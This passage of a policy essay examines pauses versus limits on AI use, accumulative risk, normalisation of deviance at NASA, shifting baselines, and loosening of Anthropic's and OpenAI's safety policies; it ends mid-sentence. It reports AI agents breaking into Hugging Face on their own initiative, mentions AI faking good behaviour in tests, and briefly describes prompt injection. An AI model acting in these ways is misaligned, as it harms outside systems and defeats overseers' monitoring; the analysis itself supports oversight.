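These are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a model of AI progress that nobody can yet test. But if they are roughly right, an institution with a two-year feedback cycle would get through about a fifth of one cycle before AI could do most office work, even with the longer waiting period.

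Lifland wants much more than this. He argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), has the more modest aim of slowing progress so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". That is the right purpose for a pause when risk is accumulative, but the institutions that have to keep up include schools, courts and labour ministries, which work more slowly than a company's security team.

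### Is it easier to restrain development or use?

Mowshowitz makes a strong argument against regulating the use of AI instead of its development. He asks how a world that can't agree to pause the training of powerful models could agree to limit what everyone does with them. Limits on use would have to bind firms, public bodies and individuals almost everywhere, each with a reason to cheat, whereas a pause has to bind a few laboratories and the governments that oversee them.

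He also doubts that such limits would have much effect in practice. An AI system barred from owning property could pay a person to hold it on the system's behalf. A law could require a human to approve important decisions, but that person might not understand them and might expect to be fired for slowing things down. He responds to proposals for measuring human influence by asking, "if you find an issue then what do you do about it?"

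The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting access to powerful AI relies on a single chokepoint. The restrictions offer little protection once someone trains or copies a capable model outside them, and a society that relied on them may have no other defence ready.

Mowshowitz is probably right about which agreement is harder to reach, and Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that a pause fails more completely. A pause by nine of ten capable laboratories has failed if the tenth builds a superintelligence that escapes control. But if nine of ten hospitals have their doctors keep practicing diagnosis without AI, the patients of those nine are better off whatever the tenth does. Limits on use can therefore be worth having at a level of compliance that would make a pause nearly worthless.

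This advantage disappears where those who ignore a rule drive out those who follow it. A software company that insists on human review may lose its customers to a foreign rival within a year, and an army that does the same may fear losing to a faster enemy. A family court faces no such pressure, because parents usually can't take a custody dispute to a cheaper court abroad. The same is largely true of schools, benefit offices and police forces. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore much stronger for world markets and military competition than for public services, where a country can keep people in charge if it accepts the cost.

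Incident reporting and liability also require less agreement than a ban, since people can keep using AI. But Mowshowitz's question about what happens after someone finds a problem still applies. If the only solution is for everyone to use AI less, people will again need to coordinate.

### How timelines and alignment difficulty change the choice

Much of the debate on AI policy is about which of three strategies to choose. Cooperative development uses national and international rules to keep careful developers ahead, then relies on their AI systems to defend against dangerous ones. Strategic advantage means that the United States or an alliance speeds up its AI development, perhaps by nationalising its laboratories, to gain a lead that nobody can challenge. A global moratorium uses international control of computing power to stop development above some capability level.

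The choice depends heavily on how hard alignment is and on how soon AI could replace a remote worker at any task. For someone who starts with no preference, a plausible ranking is:

| Time until such AI | Alignment easy | Alignment very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Moratorium |
| 5–20 years | Cooperative development | Moratorium |
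| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Over decades, ordinary regulation and alignment research both have time to succeed. If there are only a few years but alignment is easy, the main worries are misuse and hostile rivals, which a dominant power might contain. If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins the race, because nobody could control the result. When alignment difficulty is between these extremes, AI systems might learn to fake good behaviour in tests, and cooperation would then need much better ways of detecting this.

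These judgements assume that all three strategies are possible. Cooperation is probably the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest. Switching to a stricter strategy is also easier from cooperation than from a race, because a race destroys the trust that the other two strategies need.

The ranking mainly reflects the dangers of war, misuse and loss of control, so adding accumulative risk changes it. Long timelines help both cooperation and feedback cycles. But cooperative development relies on spreading aligned AI widely and giving it important economic work, which is how people would lose influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Strategic advantage could give one government so much automated power that it no longer needs its citizens. A moratorium is the only one of the three that directly limits how completely AI can replace people, though it leaves existing models in use. Anyone who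 favours cooperation for its flexibility therefore also needs measures that address how people use AI.

### Survival stories

To estimate the chance of human survival, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that powerful AI would destroy humanity unless something prevented it, and they describe four "survival stories". In the first, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough. In the second, people ban the dangerous research. In the third, powerful AI has goals compatible with human survival. In the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

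The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that this calculation leaves out accumulative risk. A technical plateau may rule out a superintelligence, but ordinary AI systems could still spread through connected institutions and weaken them. So one survival story coming true doesn't make humanity safe. Suppose the worlds that survive the first danger still face a 10% chance of accumulative catastrophe. The total risk then rises from about 6% to about 16%. The 10% is an assumption, but even a modest figure can exceed the risk in the original calculation.

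Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is the most likely route to a ban. Vredenburgh finds this convincing for decisive risk but less so for accumulative risk, and gives banking as an example. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until it was close to collapse. A society that waits for an accident before acting may get no useful warning. She recommends monitoring and testing the system as a whole, as central banks have done with stress tests since the 2008 financial crisis, but accepts that nobody yet has an equivalent for social institutions under pressure from AI.

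Vredenburgh also does not expect the precautionary principle to produce a pause. Under this principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one policy. If each of 1,000 decisions to deploy AI adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, each looks acceptable alone, but together they create a chance of about 9.5%. The principle does not require officials to consider the decisions together, and Vredenburgh doubts that they will, given how politicians have handled climate change. A legislature could solve this problem by setting one risk limit for a whole sector, as some governments do for greenhouse gas emissions, but it would first need a way to measure how much risk each use of AI adds.

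### Where the two kinds of measure help and hinder each other

A pause and a feedback cycle can make each other more effective. OpenAI halted because it had noticed a failure, and the halt gave it time for repairs. Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, disclose serious incidents and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Regulators could use the resulting records both to decide when to stop a training run and to learn from past mistakes. Unlike a single pause, his waiting period would apply to each significantly more capable model, so it would keep slowing progress without anyone having to identify one critical moment.

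However, these proposals mostly concern what happens inside AI companies, while slow harm is more likely to appear among their customers. A halt can also limit what people learn from use, because if a company holds back a new model, nobody finds out how it affects a classroom or a clinic. Releasing it sooner would provide that evidence, but the people there would bear the risk. Vredenburgh raises a sharper version of this problem, in which a regulator keeps safety rules loose in the hope that an accident will build support for a ban, and so uses the victims as a means to help others.

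Success with alignment could worsen harm that builds up slowly. Employers hesitate to give important work to software that might ignore instructions or invent facts. If researchers made AI systems dependable, employers would hesitate less, and people could lose their part in decisions faster.

Quick repairs can also weaken the case for a longer pause. When a company finds a fault, fixes it and resumes training within two weeks, politicians may reasonably conclude that oversight works. They may be right about security faults, but a gradual loss of skill or trust would never have caused a halt. To use pauses against slow harm, a government would have to decide in advance what measured change would trigger one, such as a given fall in doctors' accuracy when they work without AI.

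## Why do people and organisations stop noticing a slowly growing danger?

People judge danger against what they are used to, and that changes as the danger grows. A government that decides in advance what will trigger action protects itself against this shift in judgement.

People and organisations can stop noticing a slowly growing danger through normalisation of deviance or a shifting baseline. In normalisation of deviance, an organisation's staff see a departure from their own safety standards, nothing bad follows, and they come to treat the departure as acceptable. With a shifting baseline, whole populations and generations measure change against recent experience, so they underestimate how much has changed in the long run. Staff who normalise a fault still know about it, but people whose baseline has shifted may not know that anything has changed. Better records can therefore correct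 a shifted baseline, but they may do little about normalisation, as the history of the space shuttle suggests.

### The Challenger O-rings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularised the term "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the seals.

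In Vaughan's account, NASA repeatedly went through the same cycle. Engineers found an anomaly and officially recorded it as a possible danger. They analysed it and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and managers formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back. Engineers compared the next anomaly with the standard set by the previous cycle, so the limit moved a long way without anyone deciding to move it that far.

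The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gives the history in detail. The main steps were these:

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did | What they now tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, a joint opened when it should have closed | Some NASA engineers called the design unacceptable; Thiokol saw no serious problem, and the basic design stayed | A joint that opens slightly |
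| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas eroded a first O-ring by 0.053 inches | Managers left it out of the top-level review before the next flight | Some erosion |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches; a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas passed a first ring and heat reached the second | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" | Gas getting past the first ring |
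| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the second lost 0.032 | The project manager imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight | Damage to both rings, if the joint had passed a stricter leak test |

The original design of the space shuttle's O-rings allowed for no erosion, but a 1984 analysis calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and treated it as within a safety margin. That was only 0.005 inches less than the damage in the laboratory test. A year later, engineers found an O-ring with nearly twice the calculated maximum erosion.

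Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, explained that the calculation assumed the first ring sealed, and this one had not. He concluded that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal a faulty seal, and that 200 pounds per square inch would be enough. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. Damage to nozzle joints had appeared on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. Both organisations knew that the test could contribute to erosion, but they accepted this because they wanted to be sure that each joint sealed.

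The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, told Mulloy that a calculation that had failed for the nozzle joint was suspect for the other joints too. Mulloy had placed no similar constraint on the "field joints" between the booster's segments, and it was a field joint that failed on Challenger. Thiokol had tested how well the rubber sprang back at different temperatures. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger launched. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay in a teleconference the night before, but the call ended with a decision to accept the risk and fly.

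### Why nobody stopped the process

The Commission emphasised managers' poor decisions and their failure to pass information upwards. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, puts more weight on how the evidence looked at the time. Some of it was mixed, because flights with damage alternated with flights without any. Some was weak, because the worst cases followed unusual conditions, such as record cold, that engineers did not expect to recur. Some became routine, because damage was so frequent that it seemed to be part of how the shuttle worked.

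NASA's structure made matters worse because senior managers relied on the project teams for technical analysis, so each review mostly confirmed what the team had already concluded. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", and it can occur without a cover-up. She also describes a "culture of production", in which meeting the schedule helped secure NASA's funding from Congress. NASA grounded the shuttle for clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay flights to investigate an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People who had followed every procedure believed they had done what safety required.

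This makes normalisation harder to prevent than simple rule-breaking. An inspector looking for broken rules at NASA would have found signed waivers.

### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and struck its left wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. The shuttle broke up when it re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

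NASA's specifications for the space shuttle prohibited debris such as loose foam. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles so badly that more than 300 needed replacing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), photographs show foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery. As the shuttle kept landing safely, engineers and managers increasingly treated the damage as a maintenance problem.

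The left "bipod ramp" on the tank shed some of the largest pieces of foam. When NASA first saw this, in June 1983, it classed the loss as an anomaly that staff had to resolve before the next flight. They repaired the tiles and closed the case without correcting the cause of the foam loss. In 1992, after another piece had caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" and another said the foam loss was not a safety issue. In October 2002 the ramp shed another large piece, which hit part of a booster. Managers declined to class this loss as an anomaly. They asked for an explanation by December, then let the deadline slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

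NASA made many changes after Challenger. It set up a new safety office, reviewed its list of critical parts and began tracking anomalies over time. But the office never got the direct authority that the Commission recommended, and later budget cuts reduced the number of safety staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and inadequate concern about anomalies had all returned by the eve of the Columbia accident. The reforms had even added to NASA's confidence, because people took the number of changes as evidence that the system was safe.

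The Board concluded that NASA had normalised foam strikes just as it had normalised O-ring damage. This is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she worked on the Board's staff and, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes, largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The comparison is therefore not independent of her theory, although the flight records are. The cases also differed in an important way, because engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, while the Board found nothing similar about foam.

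### Experiments on near misses

Two accidents at one agency can't show how common this is, but experiments can test one part of it, the effect of a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

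In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover. They learned that there was a 95% chance of a sandstorm and a 40% chance that driving through one would wreck the wheels, so driving on meant a 38% chance of losing the rover. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing of past storms. The earlier escapes had made the drivers more comfortable with the same risk. They still put the chance of damage at 40%, so they had not taken the rover's survival as evidence that it was tougher.

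A near miss can also make people more careful. In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions when they heard only that a house had escaped an earlier storm, but more when the description made clear how close the damage had come. NASA's engineers mostly saw O-ring damage as evidence that the backup worked, rather than as a sign of how close they had come to failure.

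These participants made a few hypothetical choices and had little to lose. The experiments show that a lucky escape can change a decision quickly, but they don't show that the effect builds up over nine years in a large agency with formal reviews.

### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the other mechanism in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that as normal. Stocks can therefore fall for a century while every generation sees only part of the loss, and recovery targets end up too low. One of Pauly's examples was a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the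 waters between Denmark and Sweden. Pauly later called the phenomenon "collective amnesia" in The Solutions Journal and applied it to how people in general judge the state of the world.

Researchers tested the idea by surveying 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and about four times as many depleted fishing grounds. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, although people who remembered this were still fishing nearby.

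Age alone could explain part of this difference. Someone who has fished for 50 years has had more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five, and older fishers may exaggerate past catches. But longer careers seem unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap, and other surveys have found similar patterns. In *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers tended to report a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes a Brazilian community where 73% of the older fishermen who used beach nets recognised one shark species as overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare.

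A baseline can also shift much faster, within one person's life. *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (Moore et al., 2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016 to measure how much more people posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual for their county and time of year. People posted less if similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. Their reference point for "normal" appeared to come from the weather two to eight years earlier, or about five years on average. Measured against this moving reference point, the temperatures projected for this century hardly stood out as unusual, despite large absolute warming.

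People who had stopped commenting on extreme temperatures still wrote more negative posts when they occurred, so the weather was still harming their mood. If people react to AI in the same way, a fall in complaints could mean they have stopped mentioning a problem that still affects them. The evidence is indirect because people can notice things without posting about them, and Twitter users are not typical of the population. The posts cover less than three years, so the five-year figure depends on comparing places with different recent weather.

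The way data are presented also affects how serious a slow change seems. In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people a graph of either a town's winter temperatures on a continuous scale or whether its lake had frozen each year. Both graphs reflected the same warming, but people who saw the freezing record thought climate change had affected the town more. Across experiments with 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Follow-up work with another 398 people suggested that this happens because a run of years with ice followed by a run mostly without it looks like a sudden shift.

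That impression is partly an illusion, because the warming was gradual. A yes-or-no measure can help people notice a real trend, but it could also make a harmless one look like a crisis. Many effects of AI use, such as a loss of skill among doctors, also have no natural yes-or-no measure like whether a lake froze in a given winter.

### When people become more sensitive to harm

People don't always grow more tolerant. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed participants 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots were blue throughout. For another, the share fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, participants in the second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the effect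 or paid them to stay consistent.

The same thing happened with more important judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected harmless ones. This suggests that a society might reduce the harm from AI and still believe it has made little progress, because people would have widened their idea of what counts as harm.

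But the same mechanism could make people tolerate a growing danger. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants narrowed their idea of blue. Whether blue dots became rarer or more common, participants seem to have judged each dot against the ones they had seen recently. The shifting baseline among fishers looks similar, but the comparison lasts for years.

Which effect is stronger therefore probably depends most on whether clear cases of harm are becoming rarer or more common. With AI, both could happen at once. Companies might steadily remove offensive or obviously false answers while more and more people let AI make decisions for them. The public might then complain about increasingly minor errors and pay less attention to the loss of human judgement.

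Incentives also affect what people count as a problem. Participants in the dot experiment gained nothing by calling a dot purple, whereas NASA kept its launches on schedule by calling anomalies acceptable. An inspector whose job is to find problems has more reason to count borderline cases as harmful. Levari and colleagues also required an answer for every dot, while most people using AI at work never have to decide whether a particular use was harmful.

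An organisation could test whether its standards are changing by mixing a few old cases in with new ones each year, without telling reviewers which are which. If they grade the old cases more leniently than earlier reviewers did, the organisation's standards are loosening.

### Is normalisation of deviance only visible in hindsight?

Most departures from a safety standard do not end in disaster. After an accident, investigators search the organisation's files, find a fault that people tolerated and conclude that tolerating it was the mistake, but nobody searches the files of organisations that tolerated similar faults without an accident. Dekker (2017), a critic of conventional accident investigation, describes an "old view" in which investigators explain failure by looking for people's bad judgements and wrong decisions. Investigators who explain an accident by normalisation avoid blaming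 a few bad individuals, but they can still single out whichever past decisions happened to lead to it.

Vaughan acknowledges part of this problem, warning that hindsight after Columbia draws attention to everything that went wrong and hides the mistakes that NASA's earlier reforms prevented. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objects that someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die, while NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way.

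The objection has merit. Foam came off on most shuttle flights, so anyone who predicted disaster each time would have been wrong dozens of times before being right. Relaxing a standard can also be reasonable, because designers sometimes set a limit too strictly, and a safe record is evidence that they did.

However, people can check at the time how strong that evidence is. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four occasions when the left bipod ramp had shed foam without serious consequences. If each had carried a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four would be harmless, so they were almost no evidence that the danger was small.

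The O-ring warning was even clearer. Engineers had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and then they measured 0.171. That measurement was enough to show that the prediction had failed, without hindsight about Challenger. Mulloy's explanation might have been correct for that joint, but NASA could have tested it before flying again.

These examples suggest a way to diagnose normalisation before an accident, which is to check whether people relaxed a standard because they had found the cause of a fault and tested its limits, or only because nothing bad had happened yet. Staff can also say in advance what result would make them stop, and outsiders can check whether they do. These checks cannot show how likely a disaster is. Estimating that would require following many organisations from before any accident, including those that tolerated faults and came to no harm.

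### Comparing with last year or with a fixed year

An example shows how much the choice of reference point matters. Suppose doctors working without AI diagnose 90% of test cases correctly in year 0, and this falls by one percentage point a year as they rely more on AI. The health ministry has promised a review if accuracy drops at least 6 percentage points below a reference point. That could be accuracy in the previous year, five years earlier (roughly the memory that Moore and colleagues estimated for weather), or in year 0.

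| Year | Accuracy without AI | Change from last year | Change from five years earlier | Change from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| 6 | 84% | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| 10 | 80% | −1 | −5 | −10 |
| 20 | 70% | −1 | −5 | −20 |

Only the comparison with year 0 triggers a review, in year 6. By year 20 the doctors get 30% of cases wrong, up from 10%, yet the other two comparisons give the same results as in year 5. If accuracy fell by 10 points in one year, all three would trigger a review, so a yearly comparison can catch fast harm and still miss slow harm.

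Measurement error also makes a slow fall harder to detect from one year to the next than from a comparison with year 0. If each year's figure has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The yearly fall is smaller than that, but by year 10 the total fall since year 0 is about seven times as large as that error.

If the starting year is fixed, an error in that year's test affects every later comparison. If the first test happened to give 93% instead of 90%, the review would come in year 3. Averaging several early tests would reduce this error, provided the ministry ran them before doctors came to rely on AI.

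## Are standards for AI safety drifting, and what holds them in place?

The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their own safety limits, and they can rewrite them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so several times since 2023. Critics see a slide like the one Vaughan described at NASA, while the companies answer that the first limits were guesses and that they have since learned more. A looser limit looks the same in either case, so three further questions help to tell drift from justified revision:

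- Did the company announce the change before it reached the old limit? If a limit moves whenever it starts to bind, it doesn't restrain anyone.
- Did the company give new evidence about the danger? Evidence that a limit is expensive, or that rivals ignore it, may be a reason to change it, but doesn't show that the change is safe.
- Could the same process have produced a stricter limit? If every possible finding would have led to a looser one, the findings did not matter.

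A company that started with wide safety margins because it knew little should, on average, narrow them as it learns, so several relaxations in a row do not prove drift.

### Trusting output that nobody can rely on

The broadest claim of drift comes from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). He argues that software companies have come to treat the output of language models as dependable when it isn't. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the page may follow them, an attack called prompt injection. Companies still let models act on such material. Usually nothing goes wrong, and Rehberger says companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", so they check less and may drop human oversight altogether.

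The earlier standard in this case is ordinary security practice. A summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, lists the controls that the essay says companies bypass for speed: isolating software, giving it only the access it needs, and keeping a person in charge. But these are general principles, and Rehberger doesn't point to a written limit that a particular company moved, so his claim is hard to test.

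A long harmless record with one AI assistant is weak evidence that one that can do more will be safe, because attackers choose targets by what they can gain. They have little to gain from an assistant that can only draft emails and much more from one that can move money. A million uses without a failure would suggest, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about three in a million, but only if failures occurred at random.

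Events at OpenAI partly support Rehberger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that before its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It apparently thought these precautions were sufficient until the break-in. It then extended monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation runs of its more capable models. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. However, the agents attacked on their own initiative, not on an outsider's hidden instructions, so the case does not confirm his specific warning about prompt injection.

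### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, contains a narrower promise. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their protections. It has not promised to wait if a careless rival is close behind.

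Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

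The change does fairly well on timing, since Anthropic announced it before reaching the levels whose requirements it doubted it could meet. It does worse on evidence. Anthropic cited the difficulty of measuring risk and the drawbacks of acting alone, but none of its reasons shows that the models were less dangerous than it had thought. It mainly argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. That may be right, but Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it relaxed the promise based on a forecast.

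The third question is also awkward for Anthropic. Ambiguous tests could have justified a stricter rule, treating a model as dangerous until the company can show otherwise. Anthropic had taken this precautionary approach with earlier safeguards. Competition, by contrast, is almost always a reason to loosen the rules.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. They have a good case, because the earlier commitment did not depend on what rivals did. But "drift" is probably the wrong word, because Anthropic decided to accept more risk in one large, public change and explained why. Anyone who disagrees can say which part of Anthropic's forecast is wrong.

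### Small revisions that add up

Anthropic's smaller revisions look more like drift. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes the following, where ASL-3 is a set of protections aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons:

| Date | Earlier standard | Later standard | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full capability tests every three months | Every six months | Three months forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality |
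| October 2024 | A sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold | Informal estimates of future progress | The science could not support a precise buffer |
| March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Reconsider every threshold when safeguards go up | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop insiders working for the most sophisticated states | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks in question |
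| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees do; the rest see lightly redacted ones | Some information is too sensitive as the company grows |

The first change followed a breach. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work. Those three days surely added very little risk, and better tests may be worth waiting for. But the company doubled the interval, when a short grace period would have dealt with the overrun itself.

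The change on insiders took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3. Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, since large numbers of people are more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it. But Anthropic could have made this argument about the threat earlier, and the company cited no new finding.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a limit can change when it is reinterpreted. In February 2026, the company set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April it specified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would probably be easier, because progress also depends on computing power. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if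 progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Both times, Anthropic chose an interpretation under which a model would cross the threshold later. The company says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is a coherent aim, but under this definition AI could take over much of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

Some revisions tightened standards. Anthropic added thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside review. Since May 2025, however, every change to the limits whose direction is clear has loosened them, while most changes to reporting and review have added duties. NASA also added reviews after the Challenger disaster while it grew more tolerant of foam damage to its shuttles,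 so more oversight is weak evidence that the limits are holding.

### The same verdict with less confidence

A threshold can stay the same on paper while the evidence that a model is below it gets weaker. AI companies publish this evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But in the cards for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident that a model was below this threshold, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

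If the standard drifted, Anthropic kept the same verdict while becoming less confident in it. A reader who looked only for the words "does not cross" would have seen no change. The drop in confidence would have been obvious if each card had given the probability that its model had crossed the threshold, say 2% in one card and 10% in a later one.

The alternative reading is stronger here than in most of the other cases. Anthropic disclosed its doubts, and when it released Opus 4.5 it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which served as a fixed point of comparison. It took on this duty before it thought a model had crossed the threshold, because the evidence had become less reassuring.

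Version 3.0 partly replaced that fixed point with a moving one. Anthropic now publishes a general risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must discuss how a newly released model affects risk if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. Several small improvements could each fall below this threshold, although the next regular report should catch them. Blind regrading of old cases, as suggested in the previous section, could also reveal drift in the wording of system cards.

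### OpenAI's moving reference points

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that from April 2025 it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are added.

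Two other changes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) matter more. The framework no longer tracks persuasion, which had been one of its main risk categories. OpenAI argues that persuasion needs solutions across society and does not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It cited no measurement showing that persuasion had become less dangerous. The framework also now tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm that builds up over years will usually fail that criterion until late, because for most of that time people could still correct it.

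Manipulation later reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". OpenAI (2026) wrote it to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This suggests that law can keep a category in place after a company has dropped it from its own policy, though the newer document doesn't restore persuasion to the Preparedness Framework.

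The second important change lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do restrict OpenAI, but they still tie its standard to the behaviour of the least careful competitor, and the standard could fall again if that competitor relaxes further. OpenAI wrote this shifting baseline into its rules and announced it long before it had to use it.

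Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first real test of the framework's top level, called Critical. The 2025 text told OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model got there. The sequence in 2026 was different:

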